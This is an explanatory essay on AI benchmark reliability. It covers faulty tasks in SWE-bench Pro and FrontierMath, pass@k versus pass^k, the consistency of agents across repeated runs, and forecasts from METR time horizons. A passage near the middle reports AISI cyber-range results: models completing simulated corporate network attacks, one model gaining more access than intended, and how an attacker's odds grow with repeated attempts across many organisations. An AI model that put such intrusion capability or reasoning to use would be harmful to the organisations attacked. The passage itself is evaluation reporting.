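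OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro as well. An automated filter checked all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the counts exclude any broken tasks among them.

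The faults do not limit scores to 70 percent, since the best model had already scored 80.3 percent. Some faults make a task easier to pass. In 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault the engineers named most often was weak tests, which let an incomplete fix pass. A vague description may also leave a model with a fair chance of guessing what the tests require. To find the ceiling, an auditor has to count the tasks that no correct answer can pass, which are fewer than the tasks with faults.

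Early estimates of a benchmark's error rate can be far too low. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7 percent of the problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath were faulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) used 10 percent to be on the safe side. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and most of the flags seemed valid.

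The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed out of 350, or 42 percent, leaving 338. The 42 percent is a share of the entire benchmark, unlike the 59.4 percent for SWE-bench Verified. But it includes errors of every kind, so it does not mean that the old ceiling was 58 percent.

The difference matters for a model with a mid-range score. If 10 percent of the problems are unpassable, a model that scores 60 percent solves 67 percent of the sound problems. If a third are unpassable, the same score means that it solves 90 percent of the sound problems and has little room left to improve. A forecaster who relied on the 2025 estimate could therefore have badly overestimated the remaining distance.

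Correcting a benchmark can also change scores when the models stay the same. Earlier in 2026, according to the change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, staff found a fault in the grading of one problem and in the wording of another. Two versions of GPT-5.2 turned out to solve both. On a set of 48 problems, two more correct answers raise a score by about 4 percentage points. If a curve combines scores from before and after a correction, some of the apparent progress will come from the correction unless the old models are rescored.

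### Ceilings estimated from the curve

Auditing hundreds of problems takes a lot of work, and it is easier to estimate the ceiling from the scores. *A Rosetta Stone* fixes the ceiling at 100 percent, but a forecaster can also treat it as an unknown and choose the value that fits best. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* does this with the record scores on each of five benchmarks. It puts the ceiling at 94 percent for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and at 92 percent for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the best-fitting curve levels off at 104 percent.

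No model can score 104 percent. The paper reasonably takes the figure to mean that HumanEval had not yet saturated, but the figure also shows that the scores determine the ceiling only loosely. The formula doesn't include the maximum possible score, and if the record scores have not clearly begun to flatten, a wide range of ceilings fits them almost equally well. Forbidding values above 100 would remove the impossible answer without making the estimate more precise. The other two ceilings, 92 and 94, could easily be several points off too, and nobody would notice because both are plausible.

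The curves are fitted to very few records, seven for MMLU, eight for GPQA Diamond and ten for HumanEval, and each S-curve has four adjustable numbers. The paper compares the fits by AIC, a score on which lower is better and differences of less than about 2 mean little. For MMLU, the logistic curve scores 25.9, the Gompertz curve 26.1 and a straight line 27.0, so there is little evidence for a ceiling. For GPQA Diamond, a straight line scores 29.6, much worse than the S-curves' 16.7 and 16.8, which is real evidence of flattening. For GSM8K and MATH, the remaining two benchmarks and both sets of mathematics problems, a straight line fits best and gives no ceiling.

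Even a reliable estimate that GPQA Diamond scores level off at 92 percent would not explain why. The last 8 percent of the questions could have wrong answer keys, in which case better models would not raise the score. Or the questions could be valid but much harder than the rest, like the difficult fifth in the example above, and the score would start rising again once models became able to answer them. To find out which, someone has to check the questions that the best models still get wrong.

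## Sixty percent of the tasks or sixty percent of the attempts

Running a model on the same tasks again is an easy way to learn more about the ones it gets wrong. Suppose two systems both score 60 percent on 100 tasks. The fixed system solves only the same 60 tasks in every run. The erratic system has a 60 percent chance of solving each task on every attempt.

Suppose one system always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks, and another has a 60 percent chance of solving each task on every attempt. A single run's score isn't enough to distinguish them, because the first system scores exactly 60 and the second usually scores within five points of that. Averaging more runs doesn't help, since the second system's average approaches 60 too. Comparing two runs task by task does reveal the difference, because the first system's results stay the same while the second system's results change on about 48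 of the 100 tasks (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48).

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) credits pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and pass^k to Yao and colleagues, who introduced it with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

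If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

For five attempts, the erratic system has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.4^5, or 99 percent, and a pass^5 of 0.6^5, or 8 percent. The fixed system scores 60 percent on both. Many systems fall in between, so the table adds a mixed system, which solves half of the tasks 90 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent.

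| System | Average score | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 60% | 92% | 30% |
| Erratic | 60% | 99% | 8% |

In practice, researchers don't know p and must estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks with eight attempts at each, counts how many of the possible groups of k attempts contain only successes. If a model succeeds in 5 of 8 attempts, 10 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 36 percent. Squaring the observed rate of 5/8 would give 39 percent. That method overestimates pass^2 on average, because chance variation in the observed rate raises the average of its square.

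### When retrying gets to 99 percent

A user of the erratic system who recognises a success and stops there needs 1.7 attempts on average. The success rate is 97 percent with up to four attempts, 99.6 percent with six and 99.9 percent with eight. Each attempt removes 60 percent of the remaining failures, so adding a nine of reliability takes ln(10) / ln(2.5), or about 2.5, attempts. As in Karpathy's account, each nine takes a constant amount of work, but here the work is extra runs instead of years of engineering.

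That requires attempts to be independent. Retrying never helps the fixed system. The mixed system needs eleven attempts to reach 99 percent because nearly all its remaining failures are on the hard half of the tasks. Rerunning only the failed tasks is a simple way to tell the three systems apart. On the second attempt, the erratic system would solve 60 percent of them, the mixed system 37.5 percent and the fixed system none.

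A person or program also has to recognise the failures. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result but also accepts a fraction m of the wrong ones, and the system tries again until the checker accepts. The odds that the accepted result is correct are then 1.5 / m. If the checker misses one failure in ten, the odds are 15 to 1, or 94 percent, and more attempts will not raise that percentage. Reaching 99 percent requires a checker that misses at most one failure in 66.

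Retrying also assumes that a failed attempt does no lasting harm. The same formula applies, with m now the share of failures that do irreversible damage, such as deleting a customer's records. Even with a perfect checker, if one failure in ten does such damage, the system has a 94 percent chance of succeeding before it does any. Some benchmark designers consider retries unrealistic for their users. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), on industrial maintenance, uses pass^k because repeating runs until one works is impractical there. *BC-Bench* (2026), on programming for business software, leaves out pass@k because it doesn't match the intended use.

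### Voting without a checker

Without a checker, a user can run the system several times and take the most common answer. This is far less efficient. On a question with two possible answers, three votes from the erratic system raise the success rate from 60 to only 65 percent, and 21 votes raise it to 83. With n votes, the share of correct ones averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of √(0.24 / n). For a 99 percent chance that this share exceeds one half, the margin of 0.1 has to be 2.33 standard deviations, so

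n = 0.24 × (2.33 / 0.1)² ≈ 130.

With a perfect checker, about five attempts would be enough, because only one has to be correct, while in a vote a majority must be. Voting takes fewer attempts on questions with many possible answers if the wrong answers differ from one another.

Even 130 votes are enough only if the errors are independent. As the number of votes grows, the result of the vote settles on the system's most frequent answer to each question, whether or not it is right. If the mixed system's tasks each had two possible answers, voting would raise its success rate from 90 percent to nearly 100 on half of them but lower it from 30 percent to nearly zero on the other half, so the overall score would fall from 60 percent to about 50.

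Using several different models might help, if they make different mistakes. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI agents often share training data and tend to fail in correlated ways. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking.) Even if the correlation between any two votes is only 0.1, an unlimited number of votes is worth only about ten independent ones, and the success rate stays at roughly 75 percent.

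### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. They set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero where possible, so their results may overstate how consistent agents are in ordinary use.

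For each task they calculated an outcome consistency of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and then averaged over the tasks. Five identical outcomes score 1, and an even split would score 0. The fixed system would get 1. The erratic system would get about 0.23, which is higher than the 0.04 the formula gives for p̂ = 0.6, because five runs often split more unevenly than 60 to 40.

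The real agents score between 0.55 and 0.87 on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. One agent with an average success rate of 62 percent scores 0.69, so two runs of the same task end differently about 19 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the erratic system. This agent is closer to the fixed system, and retries would help it much less than the formula for independent attempts implies. These scores replace lower ones from the study's preprint, which used a mistaken formula under which every task with mixed results scored zero. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36.

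Rabanser and colleagues still consider this consistency low. They describe an airline agent that grants the same refund request in three of five runs and refuses it in the other two. Customers in identical circumstances would get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and create legal liability. If the agent instead failed on a fixed set of tasks, the airline could find those tasks and give them to people. A user who can check results and retry safely would prefer the erratic agent, because retries can raise its success rate to 99 percent but don't help with tasks an agent always fails.

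The evidence is less clear on whether consistency improves as success rates rise. The study's overall reliability score improved only a little over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily. But that score also includes how well agents judge their own chances of success and how they cope with reworded instructions. The four most accurate agents on the tracker, with success rates of 75 to 80 percent, also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency alone. Some of this is arithmetic, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent too, and the least accurate agent, with a success rate of 17 percent, has the fifth-highest consistency score, at 0.80.

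Agents with similar averages can differ a lot in consistency. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on the logic of video games, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 both averaged 34.7 percent over three runs. GLM-5.2 solved 22 percent of the tasks every time and Kimi-K3 solved 15 percent, though Kimi-K3 solved slightly more at least once (51 percent against 49). A system with a 34.7 percent chance of success on every attempt at every task would have solved about 72 percent at least once and 4 percent every time. Coding agents in *SWE Atlas* (2026) showed a similar spread, with scores two to three times higher when one success in three attempts was enough than when all three had to succeed.

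The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In one setting of *Bank-World*, a Gemini model solved 19 of the 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts (a pass@8 of 76 percent), and an Opus model solved 17 (68 percent). But Opus solved six tasks on all eight attempts (a pass^8 of 24 percent), while Gemini solved none every time. With so few tasks, Gemini's lead on pass@8 could easily be chance, but Opus's lead on pass^8 is less likely to be.

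Some failures hardly vary between attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents three times on multi-stage analytical tasks. In one category, 11 of the agents did not get a single task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11 percent of tasks. The paper also reports that the failures recurred from one attempt to the next, which these scores alone don't show because erratic agents could also score this low.

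Repeating an identical task also understates the variety of real work. A company wants an agent that can handle every request of a certain type, even when the details differ. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) therefore used ten different versions of each type of office task. An agent that worked through predefined tools succeeded on at least one version of 33 to 55 percent of the types, depending on the model, but it did not succeed on all ten versions of any type. An agent that worked through a computer's command line did much better on some well-specified jobs, handling all ten versions of 69 percent of the catalogue requests. But it did not handle all ten versions of any task in the categories where it had to read or calculate a displayed value.

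### When one success is enough

A programmer who needs one fix that passes a good set of tests can throw away the failed attempts, so a success rate of 60 percent per attempt, or even 30, may already be well above what they need. The same can be true of computer break-ins, as AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network illustrates.

AISI estimates that the simulation, called The Last Ones, would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, so counting steps instead of completed attacks would raise its score from 30 to 69 percent. In May, AISI reported the 6 successes in 10 attempts, which came from a newer version of the same model.

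At 30 percent per run, the chance of at least one success in ten independent runs is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 percent. At 60 percent per run, it is 99.99 percent. The improvement between the two versions therefore doubled the chances of an attacker with a single attempt but made little difference to one with ten. These figures assume that the observed rates are the true rates. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 7 percent, and at that rate all ten runs would fail about half the time.

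Real attackers might not get ten independent runs. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, the owner might notice a failed attempt and shut the intruder out. Attackers could get around this by attacking many organisations once each. If they already had a foothold in ten networks as weak as the simulated one, a 30 percent success rate would give them three successful attacks on average.

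AISI has since built harder simulations, including one with stronger security. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run of that simulation, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

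A perfect record over 12 runs shows that success is common but not that it is nearly certain. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would complete all 12 about one time in twenty. AISI would need 59 successes in a row to rule out a rate below 95 percent with the same confidence, and 299 to rule out a rate below 99 percent.

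## How task length changes the distance to near-certain success

A system that succeeds on 60 percent of day-long tasks may already succeed on nearly all five-minute ones. How far it is from 99 percent success depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures this decline for software work and tracks how the length of tasks that AI systems can handle is growing.

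### From task times to time horizons

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times paid professionals, with about five years of experience on average, as they attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that limits the influence of one very slow person. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure.

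METR fits a logistic curve to these results, with the logarithm of task length replacing the date from earlier examples. The task lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 percent are the agent's 50 and 80 percent time horizons. These horizons measure difficulty by how long a person would take, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

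ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where p is the success rate, t is the length of the task, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is the log-odds it loses each time the task length doubles. At 50 percent the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β). For any other success rate q, the horizon is

t_q = 2^((α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β).

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original task set, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first horizon is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. The log-odds of success fall from 1.386 at 80 percent to 0 at 50 percent, so the slope per doubling of task length is β = 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.405. With that slope, the model should succeed on 71 percent of one-hour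 tasks.

On a larger task set, Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, had horizons of at least 16 hours and about 3 hours. The ratio between them is therefore at least 5.3, and the slope is at most 0.57. With a steeper slope, the success rate falls faster as tasks get longer, but it also rises faster as the agent's horizon grows.

### How fast the horizons grow

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. It found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (95 percent interval 107 to 161) and every 89 days since 2024. The old set had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so changing the tasks alone changed the figures noticeably.

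The reported doubling time in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

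METR needed longer tasks because few of its existing ones were still hard for models. In its February 2026 progress report, it called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated", and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. David Rein of METR insisted on Twitter that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. Data on human completion times are also limited, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set and used estimates for the other 26.

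The doubling time seems less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating human times as uncertain rather than exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time would change if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were also more skilled, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test that.

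### A constant chance of failure per minute

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account of METR's results in 2025. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of fatal failure in every minute of a task, however long it has already worked. If that chance is λ per minute of human working time, the success rate falls by a fraction λ for each minute added to the task, so

p = exp(−λt).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and its half-life, h = ln(2) / λ, is the 50 percent time horizon. The success rate is 50 percent for a task one half-life long and 25 percent for a task twice as long.

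One measured horizon then determines all the others. The 80 percent horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 32 percent, of the half-life, and the 99 percent horizon is 1.45 percent of it. The table shows the resulting horizons for Opus 4.5 alongside those from the logistic curve through the model's two published horizons.

| Success rate | Longest task, half-life model | Longest task, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
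| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 95% | 21 min | 2 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

The half-life model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, more than three times the published 27 minutes. It does better for Mythos Preview, where a half-life of 16 hours would give an 80 percent horizon of about 5 hours instead of 3. In both cases, success falls to 80 percent at shorter task lengths than the half-life model predicts.

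The same arithmetic works with steps in place of minutes. If a task has 100 steps and any wrong one ruins it, a 60 percent success rate corresponds to an error rate of 0.51 percent per step, because 0.9949^100 is about 0.6. A 99 percent success rate requires an error rate of 0.01 percent per step. The agent has to reduce its error rate by a factor of about 51, although its accuracy on a single step rises by only half a percentage point.

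### From 60 to 99 percent in both models

Suppose a system succeeds on 60 percent of four-hour tasks, and time horizons double every 3.6 months. A forecaster wants to know when a system will succeed on 99 percent of four-hour tasks.

In the half-life model, where λ is the failure rate per minute and t is the task length in minutes, a 60 percent success rate means λt = −ln(0.6) = 0.511, and 99 percent means λt = 0.01005. To go from 60 to 99 percent on a task of the same length, the failure rate has to fall by a factor of 50.8, so the half-life has to grow by the same factor. That takes log₂(50.8) = 5.7 doublings, or about 20 months.

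On the logistic curve, going from 60 to 99 percent requires the log-odds to rise by 4.190, and each doubling of the horizon adds β. With Opus 4.5's slope of β = 0.405, this takes 4.190 / 0.405 = 10.3 doublings, or about 37 months. A system at 60 percent in November 2026 would then have a successor at 99 percent at the end of 2029, compared with the summer of 2028 by the other calculation.

| Target, starting from 60% | Half-life model | Logistic, slope of Mythos Preview | Logistic, slope of Opus 4.5 |
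|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 doublings, 8 months | 3.1 doublings, 11 months | 4.4 doublings, 16 months |
| 95% | 3.3 doublings, 12 months | 4.4 doublings, 16 months | 6.3 doublings, 23 months |
| 99% | 5.7 doublings, 20 months | 7.3 doublings, 26 months | 10.3 doublings, 37 months |
| 99.9% | 9.0 doublings, 32 months | 11.3 doublings, 41 months | 16.0 doublings, 58 months |

The values in the middle column are minimums, because Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon could be well above 16 hours. If it were 24 hours, the 99 percent target would take 9.1 doublings instead of 7.3.

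In both calculations, going from 60 to 99 percent takes the same number of doublings for ten-minute tasks as for week-long ones. How long that takes depends on the doubling time. With the 89-day doubling time that METR found for the period since 2024, the two estimates would be 17 and 30 months. With the 196-day doubling time of the full series, they would be 37 and 67 months. All four estimates assume that horizons keep doubling, although some critics have fitted a flattening curve to the same data.

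For tasks of a fixed length, the logistic fit predicts that success will follow a logistic curve over time, gaining 0.113 units of log-odds a month. This is somewhat less than the 0.14 from AISI's self-replication scores. The half-life model gives a Gompertz curve, which reaches 99 percent well before the logistic one. In the forecasts from AISI's scores, the Gompertz curve got there almost two years later than the logistic one. The order differs because both AISI curves had to pass through the same scores of 5 and 60 percent, whereas the curves here share a doubling time and a single score.

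An older score on tasks of the same length would therefore help to choose between the half-life model and the slope from Opus 4.5. The rise from 5 to 60 percent takes 2.6 doublings, or about nine months, in the half-life model, and 8.3 doublings, or 30 months, with the slope from Opus 4.5. If systems needed two years or more to make that rise on four-hour tasks while horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the half-life model's 20-month forecast for the rest is much too optimistic.

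### Why the models part near the top

At success rates above about 90 percent, the failure rate in the half-life model is close to λt, so it halves each time the horizon doubles. With the logistic slope from Opus 4.5, each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by exp(−0.405), or 0.67, which removes about a third of the failures. Adding a nine, which means cutting failures tenfold, therefore takes about 5.7 doublings with this slope, compared with 3.3 in the half-life model.

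A likely reason for the shallower slope is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a roughly even chance on every task of that length, six runs would all end the same way on only a few percent of tasks. The half-life model, taken literally, is wrong about individual tasks, though it could still describe an average over them.

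The average changes shape when failure rates vary. Suppose each task has its own λ, drawn from an exponential distribution, with many low values and a few very high ones. The average success rate is then 1 / (1 + t/h), which is exactly a logistic curve in log task length with a slope of 0.69. The 50 percent horizon becomes 4 times the 80 percent one, compared with 3.1 in the pure half-life model, and going from 60 to 99 percent takes 6.0 doublings instead of 5.7. Real ratios between the two horizons have been higher still, at 4.6 for OpenAI's o3 and 5.5 for GPT-5, according to METR figures given in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. So tasks of equal length probably differ in failure rate even more than in this example, and the hardest of them slow progress toward 99 percent.

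Hardly any measurements directly test success rates near 99 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate. In a set of 228 tasks, three that are impossible to pass are enough to keep the average below 99 percent. At that level, the published curves are therefore extrapolated mostly from tasks that models pass some of the time.

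In a March study, METR (2026) examined how much its results depend on the choice of statistical model. Reasonable alternatives mostly gave results within the published intervals, which are wide, and the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. METR had also just corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent, which is about a third of a doubling, or five weeks of progress. These findings are reassuring about the middle of the curve, but they don't test the 99 percent horizon, where two curves that agree exactly at 50 percent gave different estimates for the same model, one of 4 minutes and the other of 7 seconds.

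Nguyen and Fithian found a more specific problem when they estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumes. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For Opus 4.5, the logistic curve places the 80, 90 and 95 percent horizons at 27, 7 and 2 minutes, which span almost exactly the range where difficulty hardly rises. If a 2-minute task is barely easier than a 27-minute one, the success rate will not climb from 80 to 95 percent between them, and the 95 percent horizon could be far below 2 minutes.

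### Errors that lead to more errors

The half-life model also assumes that an agent is as reliable late in a task as at the start. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They begin with the same arithmetic as the 100-step example. If an agent gets each step right with probability a and never corrects a mistake, it completes tasks of ln(s) / ln(a) steps with success rate s.

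| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, even though the gain looks trivial on a benchmark of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that people who see diminishing returns in short tests can therefore miss large gains on long tasks. The length also doubles for someone who needs 99 percent success on the whole task, but it starts out much shorter.

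In the experiment, language models received a list of words, each paired with a number. Every turn, they were told which words to look up and added those words' numbers to a running total. The models didn't have to plan anything or know any facts, so the experiment tested only their ability to carry out instructions. Even models that were almost perfect on the first turn became less accurate as the turns went on.

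Longer inputs alone might have caused this decline. To isolate the effect of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model had in its record, the more likely it was to make another. Larger models still showed this effect, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not.

How much this matters for near-complete success depends on whether a single error ruins the task. If it does, as in the table, nothing that happens afterwards changes the result. Clustering then even helps, because for a given average error rate, more runs contain no errors. Clustering does harm when a task can survive one or two mistakes but not a dozen.

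Agents can also catch their own mistakes, which makes near-certain success easier to reach. On the 100-step task, an agent that still makes errors on 0.51 percent of steps but notices and repairs 98 percent of them succeeds 99 percent of the time. Checking gives this agent the same 51-fold improvement that more accurate steps would. METR's tasks leave room for such repairs. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself acknowledges that few of its tasks punish a single mistake. An agent's success rate could be much lower on jobs of the same length where a wrong step, such as sending a mistaken payment, can't be undone.

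### Does a 50 percent horizon say anything about reliability?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, has objected that people can learn nothing about reliability from a horizon at 50 percent success. Few employers would keep a programmer whose work failed half the time. For Mythos Preview, a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would imply a 99 percent horizon of about 14 minutes in the half-life model, and about 4 minutes on the logistic curve through its two horizons. Readers who see only the 50 percent horizon cannot tell which estimate is right, or that both are so short.

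METR replies that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. Witkin rejects much of METR's method but agrees that the 80 percent figures improve at a similar rate, from a much lower level. If METR is right, reliability at a fixed task length has been rising, and the 50 percent trend can be used to estimate how fast.

The 2025 figures did not support this. On METR's original task set, the 50 percent horizon roughly tripled, from 92 minutes with o3 in April to 137 with GPT-5 in August and 289 with Opus 4.5 in November. The 80 percent horizon rose by only about a third, from 20 minutes to 25 and then 27. Predictions of reliability based on the 50 percent trend would have been far too optimistic that year.

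Mythos Preview closed most of the gap a few months later. Its 80 percent horizon of about 3 hours was nearly seven times that of Opus 4.5, and its 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours was at least three times Opus 4.5's, though the comparison is rough because the task set changed. Over a longer period, the two horizons grew at similar rates. METR estimated that GPT-4, from March 2023, had a 50 percent horizon of about 3.5 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 37 seconds. Both horizons grew by a factor of nearly 300 between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, or about eight doublings in three years, and the 50 percent horizon may have grown more because 16 hours is a lower bound.

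The standstill of 2025 was probably partly noise. The interval for the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and METR's usual method estimates a separate slope for each model from the same limited data. Nguyen and Fithian compared this method with one that gives all models the same slope. The shared slope was better at predicting results left out of the fit on 11 of 12 measures. It forces the 50 and 80 percent horizons to grow at the same rate. Its better predictions suggest that the differences between models' slopes are mostly too small to measure.

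METR's reply therefore holds over several years for 80 percent success on METR's own tasks. Real work may differ, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports only 46 percent success on its researchers' tasks of two to four hours. Nobody has measured a trend at 99 percent success, and even with similar growth, the 99 percent horizon would reach a given task length long after the 50 percent horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the delay is 22 months in the half-life model, 29 months with Mythos Preview's slope, and 41 months with Opus 4.5's slope.

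## Why early data do not show where a curve will flatten

Forecasts based on time horizons depend on the horizons continuing to double for the months or years it takes to get from 60 to 99 percent success. The doubling can't continue forever, but forecasters can learn very little from the data about when it will end until the slowdown is well under way.

### Two ceilings, one early curve

A logistic curve follows the equation

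dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L)

where x is the growing quantity, L is its ceiling and k is its growth rate at the start. The part in brackets acts as a brake. When x is 5 percent of the ceiling, the brake slows growth by 5 percent. That would lengthen METR's 131-day doubling time since 2023 to 138 days, a change far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year.

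| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

After three years the first two columns differ by 6 percent, although one ceiling is ten times the other. In practice the curves are even harder to tell apart, because the forecaster doesn't know k either, and a different value of k can remove much of the early gap.

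More precise data would help if the brake were sure to have this form, but it need not. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Even unlimited perfect data from the first half of a curve with a ceiling of 100 would fit a ceiling of 1,000 equally well. The paper also reports simulations of two epidemics, each spreading through a small group and a large one. The groups' levels of immunity and incubation periods differed between the two simulations, yet the case counts were the same for 18 days before they diverged sharply.

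### A known ceiling is only part of the answer

A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so its ceiling is roughly known, although faulty test items can lower it. Task length and installed solar capacity have no such limit, so a forecaster who fits an S-curve to them has to estimate the ceiling from the data. The ceiling is therefore harder to estimate for a two-hour time horizon than for a 60 percent success rate.

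But a known ceiling doesn't determine how fast a curve approaches it. Sandberg and colleagues draw several curves that have the same ceiling and are identical up to the halfway point, but then close the remaining gap at very different speeds.

Curves that nearly match up to 60 percent can lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a success rate x grows exponentially up to 50 percent. Above that, its growth rate is multiplied either by 2(1 − x) or by the square of 2(1 − x). Both versions approach 100 percent. If each takes 24 months to go from 5 to 60 percent, they pass 50 percent within a week of each other. From 60 percent, the first needs another 20 months to reach 99 percent, and the second needs another 20 years.

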